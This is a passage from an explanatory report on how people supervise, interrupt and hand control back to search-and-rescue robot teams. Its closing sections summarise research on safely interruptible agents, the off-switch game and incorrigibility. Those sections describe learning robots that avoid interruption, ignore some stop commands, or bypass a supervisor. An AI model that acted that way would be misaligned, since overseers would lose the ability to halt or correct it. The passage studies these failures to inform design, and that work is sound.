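| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence, but it is indirect at best, because the better-connected swarm found fewer targets and the delay also left people steering with outdated information. A more direct test would vary the time between orders without changing the communication delay. The predictions are more useful to a rescue service because they recovered most of the performance lost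 to the delay. The same kind of display could help a supervisor fly a drone over a slow link.

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) studied when to order a swarm to change from one shape to another. Earlier studies had found that giving an order as early as possible doesn't always get the swarm to its new goal soonest. Participants learned to come close to the best moment, and displays showing how far the robots agreed with each other could improve their performance. Without such practice, the best moment is hard to find, because software has to predict how long the swarm would take to settle after orders given at different times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating the best moment from the time since the last order, how accurately the robots hold their direction and how well they stay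 together.

The eight flood robots have their own tasks and don't copy each other's headings, so the effect on them should be smaller, though it could still appear during an auction. If the supervisor assigns cell 7 to drone 3 while the drones are exchanging bids, another drone may win the cell before it receives the order, and both will set off. The supervisor should always send a stop order immediately, but loses little by waiting to assign a cell if the bids settle within five seconds.

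### Taking the controls

A person who takes over a drone has to find out where it is, what is near it and what it was about to do. Experiments with partly automated cars suggest that drivers can grab the wheel within seconds but need longer to understand the traffic. A flood supervisor may need even longer, because they must switch from a map of eight robots to an unfamiliar camera view. How much longer is uncertain, so a rescue service should measure it in drills. The instructor can announce a takeover at a random moment and time how long the supervisor takes to name the drone's height, battery charge and nearest obstacle.

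Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to take over. A drone at full speed covers 300 metres in that time, so it should hover before the handover, unless hovering is itself dangerous. The software must also handle on its own anything that happens during those 20 seconds. If it asks for help 5 seconds before a collision, the supervisor gets the blame for a crash they had no time to prevent.

Tiredness and stress make these problems worse. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, the roboticist Murphy attributes over half of failures in robot deployments to human error. She argues that an emergency always reduces what people can handle, even when the task is routine.

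Murphy's team flew drones for the civil defence department at the Kilauea volcano in Hawaii in May 2018, often in respirators and close to deafening explosions. On the third night, a squad had to repeat a routine mapping flight twice because the drone hadn't recorded its pictures properly. The next day, a drone hovered instead of climbing to take photographs. The pilot eventually discovered that the software still held an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the mainland. She blames lack of sleep, as nothing else had changed.

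That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The team never identified the mistake behind the failed mapping flights, and she concedes that the software could have been at fault. A well-rested pilot could also have overlooked the old altitude limit. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who sees a drone hovering for no apparent reason might well take the controls, when the right response is to check a setting.

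The more dangerous error happened in Florida that October, after Hurricane Michael. Two squads were mapping neighbouring areas, and one drew its area so that it overlapped the other's. The squads' two drones then flew in the overlap at the same time and height. One squad saw the other's drone, changed its own drone's height and abandoned its mission. It is unclear whether the other squad noticed.

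A takeover can create the same conflict within a single team. If the supervisor flies drone 3 down from its 60-metre band to look through a window, the drone passes through the 50-metre band assigned to another drone. The planning software should keep tracking a drone under manual control and move the others out of its way.

A research group at the University of Notre Dame has tried to anticipate such errors. Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, drew up hazard trees for small drones that act by themselves while a person supervises. For the flood team, one tree might start from "the takeover makes things worse" and branch like this:

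- The supervisor doesn't notice the request, so it needs a sound as well as a flashing light.
- The supervisor takes over the wrong drone, so the display should enlarge the chosen one and dim the rest.
- The supervisor thinks that obstacle protection is on when it is off, so the video picture should carry a warning.
- The supervisor believes the software has taken control back when it hasn't, so the robot must confirm the change.

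Vierhauser and colleagues report that their trees covered a wide variety of drone missions and helped users think about safety. The trees are therefore a good starting point, but a service can't learn from these findings how often each error happens or whether the remedies work. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, by Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, addresses the related problem of specifying what several drones and their human supervisors need from each other in an emergency.

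### When people give conflicting orders

The squads in Florida got into trouble without giving each other any orders. In the flood, three people may give conflicting orders even though each is right about the part of the situation they can see. The helicopter pilot wants every drone out of the air. The incident commander wants drone 3 to stay above the attic so that the boat crew can find the house. The supervisor knows that drone 3 can't land there and needs 40 seconds to reach a flat roof.

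One remedy is to put a single person in charge of the airspace. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a hypothetical hurricane response in which an "air boss" coordinates the movements of many drones. The pilot then has one person to call, but the service must still decide whether that person's orders outrank the incident commander's.

Under a simple precedence rule, anyone in the operation may stop a robot, but only people named beforehand may restart it. If orders conflict, the stop order takes priority. The supervisor or the robot's stored instructions determine the safe state, because the person who orders the stop may not know enough to choose it. A helicopter pilot, for example, can't know which roofs are flat. So when the pilot orders a stop, drone 3 leaves the attic at once and flies to its roof, the supervisor tells the pilot that this will take 40 seconds, and the commander radios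 the address to the boat crew.

Orders other than stop orders need a different division of authority. The airspace coordinator decides where drones may fly, the incident commander sets priorities, and the supervisor decides which robot does each task and how.

The argument for letting anyone stop a robot is that the first person to see a danger is often not in charge. A boat crew member who sees a drone coming at a colleague's head has no time to find the supervisor. People must be able to use this right in practice, though. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of human-swarm teams in crisis management, concludes that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, whether they can contest and override the system, and how their organisation appraises their decisions. If the crew member is reprimanded for a needless stop, others will hesitate to stop a robot when they see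 a danger.

There is a serious case against the rule. If 20 people can stop the whole team and each does so needlessly once in ten hours, the team will stop needlessly twice an hour. At five minutes per stop, it loses a sixth of its search time. Each additional person with this power also adds a radio that someone could steal or imitate. A stop can itself do harm, as with the firefighting robot that needs its water curtain or a drone guiding a boat to someone in the water.

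Limiting which robots each person can stop addresses much of this problem. If a boat crew can stop only the drones near its own boat, usually one of the six, the team loses about a thirty-sixth of its search time to the same two errors an hour. The service can also require stop orders to carry a code that the robots check, and it can name deputies to restart the robots when the person authorized to do so is out of contact.

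The last objection is harder to answer, because an outsider may order a robot to stop without knowing that someone could die if it does. The service could mark such a robot as protected. A stop order from anyone except the supervisor, the incident commander or the airspace coordinator would then go to the supervisor as an urgent request instead of stopping the robot immediately. This brings back the delay that the rule was meant to avoid, so the mark should be rare, visible to everybody and quick to expire.

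### Handing control back

Researchers have published more about taking control than about returning it. The closest example of returning it is Farinelli's boats, which go back to their old assignments when a whole-team alarm ends. This works because the boats stay under the plan's control throughout. But after a manual flight, the robot is somewhere the software didn't send it, has less charge, and may have done work that no one recorded.

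For the flood team, a hand-back could go like this:

1. The supervisor brings the robot to a steady state, such as a hover well clear of the house.
2. The supervisor records what they did by hand, for example which windows the drone has looked through.
3. The software lists every temporary setting, such as a switched-off protection or an altitude limit, and restores the normal value unless the supervisor decides to keep the change. This is the step that would have caught the old limit at Kilauea.
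4. The software checks the robot's position and charge, finds it a free height band and works out whether its next task is still possible.
5. The display shows the first thing the robot will do, such as "climb to 60 metres, then fly to cell 8".
6. The supervisor accepts for that robot by name, and the robot confirms. Until the confirmation arrives, the robot keeps hovering and the supervisor remains responsible for it.
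7. The supervisor watches the first part of the flight with the controls within reach.

Suppose drone 3 had flown for 15 minutes before the supervisor took it to the attic, spent 6 more there, and now has 9 minutes of charge left. Searching cell 8 would take 6 minutes, and flying home from there would take another 5 in still air, so at step 4 the software drops cell 8 from the drone's plan and puts it up for auction. The first action the supervisor sees at step 5 is then "return to base".

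## How many robots one person can oversee, and how much to leave to them

How many robots one person can oversee depends largely on how long each robot can operate without help. While the supervisor spends six minutes flying drone 3 around the attic, the other seven robots have to operate on their own.

### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can keep working *fan-out*. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level. Then

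fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the supervisor can help ten others in the meantime, for a total (the fan-out) of 11 robots. The result is sensitive to small delays. If the supervisor needs an extra 20 seconds to understand each robot's situation, the interaction time rises to 80 seconds and the fan-out falls to 8.5, barely enough for the flood team.

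The formula also assumes that the robots need attention at different times. If a storm hits the flood team and all eight robots need a minute of attention each at the same time, the last one waits seven minutes. The drones hover while they wait, which uses a total of 15 drone-minutes of battery if the supervisor helps them first, and 27 if the ground robots go first.

Requests also bunch together by chance. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of ten minutes and one minute.

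| Robots | Share of the time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Longest wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 19 s | 3 min |
| 8 | 66% | 1 min 5 s | 7 min |
| 11 | 84% | 2 min 9 s | 10 min |

With 11 robots, each waits more than two minutes on average, although the formula implies no waiting. In the same model, about three of the other seven flood robots will need help during the six minutes at the attic. Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit for calm conditions.

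### Sixteen missions, twelve of them a comparison

Robinson and colleagues measured what an operator adds to a robot team in 16 missions with the CSIRO robots that bid for tasks. Four were hour-long cave runs with an operator. The operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes of those four hours, which suggested that the robots might manage alone. The other 12 missions, each 30 minutes long, tested whether they could.

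Two very experienced operators worked on three courses in Brisbane. On each course, an operator first ran a mission in which he could intervene freely, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves. Most missions used three robots, and two missions used four robots. Each course contained 16 objects to find, including a mannequin that represented a survivor.

Even in the autonomous missions, an operator confirmed each detection because the detection software raised many false alarms. Safety observers also followed the robots and could stop them in an emergency.

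When the operators could intervene, the robots spent 70% of mission time in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy. Remote driving took about two minutes per mission. The next table shows how many of the 16 objects each team found.

| Course | Operator | With intervention | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | first | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | second | 14 | 14 |
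| 3 | first | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | second | 16 | 16 |

The teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the robots alone, but their lists for the separate missions add up to 79. The 81 apparently includes two objects that the robots detected before or just after time ran out, but that the operator confirmed too late to count.

Seven of the 11 objects separating the two totals, 90 with an operator and 79 without, come from a single pair of missions. An obstacle had narrowed a passage on the second course, and the robots working alone left much of the area beyond it unexplored. An operator said afterwards that driving a robot a little way past a chair would have got it exploring again. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with an operator and 72 without. This fits the study's finding that results were comparable in routine conditions, and suggests that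 an operator is most useful in the few moments when robots get stuck.

Teams with operators also found the first object sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for the robots alone, and covered about 11% more ground. The operators knew which terrain was dangerous. One watched a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area and fall, and said he would have moved it away if the rules had allowed it.

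Operators who were busy directing robots were slower to check and report what the robots found. They took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were only watching. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 31 seconds.

The delay was worst in the first mission. A robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission and reported it at nearly 14. In the autonomous mission that followed, the detection came more than three minutes later than in the first mission, but the report came six minutes earlier. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the operators had already seen each course before they watched the robots, and nobody had told them to report quickly. A rescue service could avoid such a delay by having someone else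 check the pictures.

### What five safety events can show

The observers recorded two safety events with an operator in control and three without, which Robinson and colleagues report as a 34% lower rate for the teams with an operator. But five events can't split more evenly than three to two, so this is the result to expect if the operator made no difference.

The result is also compatible with large differences in either direction. The two conditions had almost the same robot time, and a 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 94% to an almost sixfold increase. Detecting a real reduction of a third would take roughly 180 events, or more than 400 missions at this rate. The counts also depend on what qualifies as an event, since one of the three events without an operator was a fall in which nobody pressed the emergency stop.

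The interviews are more informative than the counts. One operator said that in an earlier run, taking over from the software had made robots roll over and damaged them. An operator also admitted that a bad mood had made him want to intervene more. Both operators gained trust in the robots by watching them, but on only three courses, and the narrow passage shows how much difference one obstacle can make.

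They also found it hard to do anything else while driving a robot remotely. One said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". So for the flood team, the number of robots matters less than whether one of them needs someone to drive it remotely.

### One commander and 100 robots

A much larger test took place at a US Army training town in Kentucky in November 2021, where two commanders took turns directing a swarm of drones and ground robots through mock urban missions for DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

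The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software chose suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play. Commanding robots in groups lets one person oversee so many. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, an operator's workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator doesn't have to control its members individually.

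Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload in four steps:

1. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise.
2. Every five seconds, software used these measurements to estimate the mental, physical, speech and hearing workload.
3. An existing model supplied a value for visual workload, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset.
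4. The software combined the five into a score that normally ran from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

The score reached the overload range in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, which is roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. But the overload was concentrated in the busiest periods. When the team launched as many robots as possible in front of visitors, the commander was overloaded for 16% of the first 35 minutes.

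The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, long enough for a flood drone at full speed to cover 3.8 km. The overload occurred while the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots, so faulty equipment can evidently be more demanding than a large swarm.

The same shift included a situation similar to the flood team's storm. Gusts reached 28 mph (12.5 m/s), and some drones began falling almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, so the commander had to fix the connection first and began recalling the drones about six minutes after the launch. A robot that can detect dangerous wind should therefore not need the commander's order to land.

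The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. The noise meter failed during every shift, and Adams and colleagues replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Those values affected the estimates of mental and hearing workload. Stress may have caused an error in the other direction by raising the commander's heart rate and making the physical workload look too high. The overload limit came from an earlier model of a person supervising a single aircraft.

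The missions also left several questions open:

- Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for hours every week. An incident commander or firefighter with a few days' training might do much worse.
- The count of 100 included simulated robots, and the robots did not all work at once. In the shift with visitors, for example, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, and the swarm included 30 simulated ones.
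- The physical robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each and searched for printed tags. A mistake could not leave a real casualty undiscovered.
- One person gave the orders, but others changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the network.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, which divided its work among five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the objectives but did not directly command the robots. The claim that one person can supervise 100 robots therefore covers only the person giving the orders, and a rescue service shouldn't take it as the crew size.

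### The San Francisco power cut

Robots can also ask for help all at once in ordinary service. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

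Despite the successful crossings, the city wanted the cars off the road. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for their removal. Waymo suspended its service. Both accounts can be true, because a fleet can handle most junctions correctly and still block traffic at the rest.

A hypothetical calculation shows why planning for the average fails. Suppose one in ten of the 7,000 crossings produced a request and each answer took 30 seconds. That would be almost six hours of work. One person could handle it if the requests were spread evenly over six hours, but if they all arrived within half an hour, answering them in that time would take 12 people.

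Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions themselves. This makes sense, because a dozen extra workers would have little to do on most days. But one wrong assumption could then lead every car to make the same mistake. As a compromise, a person could answer once for the whole fleet. In the flood, the supervisor could approve "all drones land at their prepared places" in one minute instead of answering six separate requests.

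### Whether to join the queue

When one answer can't cover every robot, the requests wait in a queue. The simplest rule is first come, first served. Another is to take the shortest job first, which reduces the average wait but can cause more harm when a long job is urgent. Suppose the attic flight takes four minutes, and each minute it waits to start causes 10 units of harm. Three other robots each need one minute of attention, and each minute one of them waits causes 1 unit. Taking the short jobs first causes 33 units of harm, while starting with the attic causes 15.

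Raeissi's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications* (2018), covers the same kind of robotic boats as Farinelli's work on interrupts and adds the option of not joining the queue, which queueing theorists call *balking*. A boat that needs help compares what it would lose by waiting with the risk of continuing alone.

Suppose a flood robot is stuck on a kerb and has a 10% chance of damaging itself if it tries to get free. If the damage counts as a loss of 20 units, the expected loss from trying is 2 units. If each minute of waiting counts as a loss of 0.5 units, the robot should join the queue only if it expects to wait less than 4 minutes.

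That rule leaves out the effect on other robots. Suppose three more are likely to join the queue behind this one. Its one-minute request makes each of them wait a minute longer, for a total loss of 1.5 units. Counting this loss, the robot should join only if its own wait is less than one minute. Robots that follow the rule therefore make the queue too long, even if each of them calculates correctly.

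But if a robot balks and then breaks down, another has to take over its task and the supervisor has to deal with the failure. Raeissi therefore had the robots use the whole team's results to learn when to balk. In simulations of boats monitoring water, this gave better results and less idle time than making every robot join the queue. However, the robots learned from simulated failures, and a rescue service would have few real ones to use. A fixed rule based on rough estimates of the consequences is easier to check, and it should never let a robot balk when a person could get hurt.

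Some robots also get into trouble without sending a request for help. One of the Brisbane operators said he couldn't tell when a robot had a motor fault until he looked and saw that it hadn't moved. The supervisor's display should therefore flag any robot that has made no progress for a minute or two, even if it reports no fault.

### How many people a police fleet needs

These staffing questions have the most money behind them in police drone programmes. The FAA's standard rules for small drones have long required a waiver for one pilot to fly several at once. In Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, says more than 100 agencies can now run multi-drone operations with FAA permission. This is a vendor's figure, and it counts agencies with permission. Police1 notes that not all of them operate a large autonomous fleet.

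Bry also says that finding staff is the biggest barrier to starting a programme. He argues that a network with 15 docks might manage with 15 operators, but that one with 168 drones would need "a gymnasium full of people". His company sells software that would reduce this number, and the comparison exaggerates the problem because only drones in flight need pilots. If each of the 168 drones flew for two hours a day, 14 would be in the air on average. Even with one pilot per flying drone, that would require about 14 pilots on duty, though a citywide emergency would need more.

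Small failures also add up in a large fleet. Bry says that about one flight in 100 used to end with the drone unable to land in its dock, and that the rate is now about one in 1,000. If 168 drones each made ten flights a day, failed dockings would fall from about 17 a day to about two. As before, the failures may not be spread evenly, because a strong wind could cause many of them in the same half hour.

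According to earlier research cited by Robinson and colleagues, one operator can practically oversee four to eight partly autonomous robots. The flood team, with eight robots, is at the top of that range. One supervisor is probably enough while the robots search on their own, but the service should have a second person ready to take over the other seven whenever the supervisor flies one by hand. The one Kentucky shift with two commanders is weak evidence for this. The commander whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded on that shift, but the same person had also worked some shifts alone without being overloaded.

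### Who should decide what

What to leave to the robots should depend first, in most cases, on how much time there is to decide. If the supervisor may take seven minutes to answer, a robot needs a safe way to handle anything that can't wait that long, even if a person would decide better. When there is time to ask, the decision should go to whichever robot or person has the relevant information. For example, a drone can measure its own battery charge, but only the boat crew may know which house the shouting came from. A person should approve any action that can't be undone if there is time to ask.

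| Decision | Time available | Who knows most | Can it be undone? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake before a wall | seconds | robot | yes | robot |
| Return with a low battery | a minute or two | robot | yes, but it wastes search time | robot, unless the supervisor overrides it |
| Land when gusts rise | under a minute | robot for the wind, people for the landing places | usually | robot, using places that people chose beforehand |
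| Choose which drone searches a cell | minutes | robots | yes | robots |
| Choose which streets to search first | minutes | incident commander | only partly | incident commander |
| Fly on from a shape on a roof | about a minute | whoever sees the picture | perhaps not | supervisor, with a time limit |
| Enter a house where a crew may be working | minutes | the crew | no | a person, with no time limit |

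The case for moving more of these decisions to the robots is stronger than it was a decade ago. The Brisbane robots did about as well alone as with operators in five of six pairs, and the operators' involvement slowed reporting. People are also the hardest part of the system to scale, because a second drone can carry the same software as the first, but training a second supervisor takes months.

There are also good reasons to keep people in charge. The robots that failed to explore beyond the narrow passage missed half of the objects on that course, and a real search might not get a second run. Software also can't settle whether a voice in an attic matters more than three unsearched streets, because someone has to answer for a judgement about people's lives. A supervisor who has too little to do may not be ready when the robots need help. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*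 (2018) reports that people perform worse when their workload is very low or very high.

The disagreement is largely about whether a robot can recognise a situation it can't handle. A robot that can do this should work alone and ask for help when necessary. Otherwise someone has to keep watching, and one person can oversee only as many robots as they can watch. The evidence from Brisbane suggests that robots can't yet recognise these situations, because the ones there didn't detect that they had left part of the course unexplored. The flood team's supervisor should therefore leave the flying and the choice of drones to the software, and spend the time this saves checking the map for cells where nothing has happened for too long.

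## Controllers that learn from being interrupted

If nothing happens in a cell for too long, the software may have learned to avoid it. This can happen when a robot's controller improves by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward.

Suppose the rescue service trains a flood drone this way over many practice missions. The drone earns 10 units of reward for searching Mill Street, where people often shelter, and 6 for searching the park. Rescue boats also land at Mill Street, so the supervisor halts the drone on half of its visits there, and it earns nothing on those visits. Its average reward for Mill Street is therefore 5 units, so it learns to search the park, although more people need help on Mill Street.

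The drone can learn to avoid people in the same way. If boat crews often stop drones that come close, a drone may learn to keep away from boats, including those whose crews need its pictures. If the drone loses points for a failed search but not for a halt, it may instead learn to get itself halted.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is the best-known attempt to keep controllers from learning to avoid interruption. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it learns to stay indoors.

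They describe an interruption by three things:

- a rule for when it starts, such as a signal from a remote control
- the behaviour the robot then follows, such as stopping all movement
- the probability, θ, that the robot obeys once the rule applies

A controller is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it still learns the best behaviour for the uninterrupted task while θ rises towards 1. However often the supervisor halts it in Mill Street, the drone should eventually choose where to search as if nobody would ever halt it again. The definition covers only what the robot learns, and the designer builds in its obedience separately, through θ.

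Two common learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the latest estimate towards

reward just received + γ × estimate for the next situation,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the next situation, Q-learning uses the estimate for the best available action. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the robot actually takes, even if an interruption forced it. The table below applies both to the flood drone, with γ close to 1.

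| Method | Action it assumes in Mill Street | Estimated worth of flying there | The drone's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one, "search" | 10 | Mill Street |
| Sarsa | the one that happens, "search" or "halt" | 5 | the park (6) |
| Safe Sarsa | one drawn from the drone's own preferences | close to 10 | Mill Street |

When the supervisor halts the Q-learning drone, its estimate for "search" stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa repairs the Sarsa algorithm by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one the drone might have chosen itself.

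Because of this property, if the halts continue, the Q-learning drone earns 5 units a visit in Mill Street when it could earn 6 in the park. This can be wasteful in a flood. If a helicopter closes the street half of the time, the drone should search elsewhere until the helicopter leaves. The supervisor should therefore mark the street as closed on the planner's map, so that the drone doesn't have to work this out from being halted. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle interruptions announced in advance, which a robot ought to prepare for.

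The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also need conditions that a flood doesn't meet. The number of possible situations must be finite, and the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, which a drone that has sunk in a river can't do. The robot must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the reward must describe the task correctly.

A learning robot needs to try everything, which conflicts with obeying every interruption. A drone that obeyed a halt on every visit to Mill Street would never learn the value of searching there, so θ, the probability that it obeys, has to stay below 1 while it learns. In one published schedule, the robot ignores a share c/√n of interruptions on its nth visit to a situation, where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, it ignores one in ten on the 100th visit and one in a hundred on the 10,000th. A smaller c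 makes the robot obey more often but learn more slowly about the places where people stop it.

No incident commander should accept a drone that ignores one stop command in a hundred near a helicopter. The simplest solution is to train the drones in simulation, then freeze what they have learned and set θ to 1 before any real mission.

### Interrupting one robot teaches the others

Making each robot safely interruptible is not enough for a team. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. The cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore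 learns to follow too closely. When Adam later sees snow on the road, he is afraid to brake, even though his brakes still work. A supervisor directing drones over a flood might similarly hesitate to halt one that has another close behind it.

Whether interruptions distort learning depends on what each robot can observe. A *joint action learner* sees what every robot does and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such robots stay safely interruptible if they explore enough and their learning rule doesn't depend on the interruptions. The proof fails for *independent learners*, which keep estimates only for their own actions.

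For example, suppose robots A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. Both have settled on 0 when a supervisor starts forcing B to choose 1 in 80% of the rounds. A's average reward for choosing 0 drops from 1 to 0.2, so A switches to 1, although nobody has interrupted it. A joint action learner would still correctly estimate the reward for both choosing 0.

However, joint learning quickly becomes impractical. If each of the eight flood robots has five possible actions, there are 390,625 combinations in every situation, compared with five for a robot that considers only its own actions.

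The remedy for independent learners is a signal, sent to every robot after each step, that indicates whether any robot was interrupted during that step. If one was, all the robots leave the step out of their training. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores the property, which for teams means that interruptions neither prevent exploration nor affect how the robots update their estimates. The team may still not learn the best possible behaviour, which these methods can't guarantee even without interruptions.

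Discarding steps also wastes experience. If people interrupt each of eight robots in 5% of steps, independently of one another, the team has to discard about a third of all steps. A robot that misses the signal will learn from steps it should have ignored.

A worse problem arises if the supervisor stops drones because of what has just happened. Suppose a drone meets a dangerous gust on one in ten visits to Mill Street, and the supervisor halts it nine times out of ten when it does. If the software discards every visit that ended in a halt, only one in 91 of the remaining visits includes a gust, and the drone learns that the street is almost always calm. The proof avoids this by assuming that an interruption depends only on the situation and the action, not on the result. A rescue service should therefore discard only the steps in which someone controlled the robot, and keep those that led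 up to the halt.

The proof also covers only robots that store their estimates in a table. Many modern controllers use neural networks instead, which El Mhamdi and colleagues left to future work. They warn that a network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions put the robots in.

### The off-switch game

Under safe interruptibility, a robot should learn nothing from being halted. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead treat a halt as evidence about what the person wants. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

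Suppose a drone could fly under a bridge to reach a roof. It estimates a 60% chance that this route is worth +10 units and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because of cables. The supervisor knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the supervisor allows the flight only when it is good.

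The drone does best by leaving its off switch alone, even if nobody has programmed it to value obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out well or badly.

People make mistakes, though. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer at a rate e, deferring is worth

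0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This falls to 0, the value of switching off, when e is about 43%. Few supervisors are that unreliable, but the 43% threshold drops sharply as the drone becomes more confident.

| Chance that the flight is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while e is below | Above that, the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | switches off |
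| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% | acts anyway |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | acts anyway |

A drone that is 99% sure would bypass a supervisor who is wrong more than about once in 50 decisions. That may be reasonable if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident drone would do the same.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula that allows separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the 60% case, if a tired supervisor presses "yes" every time without looking, deferring is worth −2, the same as acting without asking, so asking has no benefit. If the supervisor rejects everything, deferring is worth 0.

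Designers could make the robot less certain so that it defers more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They also accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

### Why a robot might still refuse

The most serious objection for a rescue service is that the robot's reward function may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. In half of those cases, the robot causes a loss of 50 units whatever the human orders. This lowers the average result by 2.5 units, more than the 2 units the robot could gain at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that ignoring the switch is better.

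Forcing the robot to obey raises the average result to 0.9 units under a sensible set of orders. But the loss returns if the robot can go around the area where the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by stopping fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch.

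The robot may also know something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a software assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
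|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1 unit. If the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant can sometimes do better by not asking, even when it has the right goal and its user is perfectly rational. Giving the user more information can also make the assistant ask less often. A flood drone and its supervisor also have different information, since the drone may detect a cable while only the supervisor knows about the helicopter.

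*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a robot that learns human preferences will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests a needless shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed. A rescue team will deliberately break the first condition, because a cautious threshold for stopping robots produces many needless stops. A robot that noticed these needless stops could conclude that most stop orders are mistakes.

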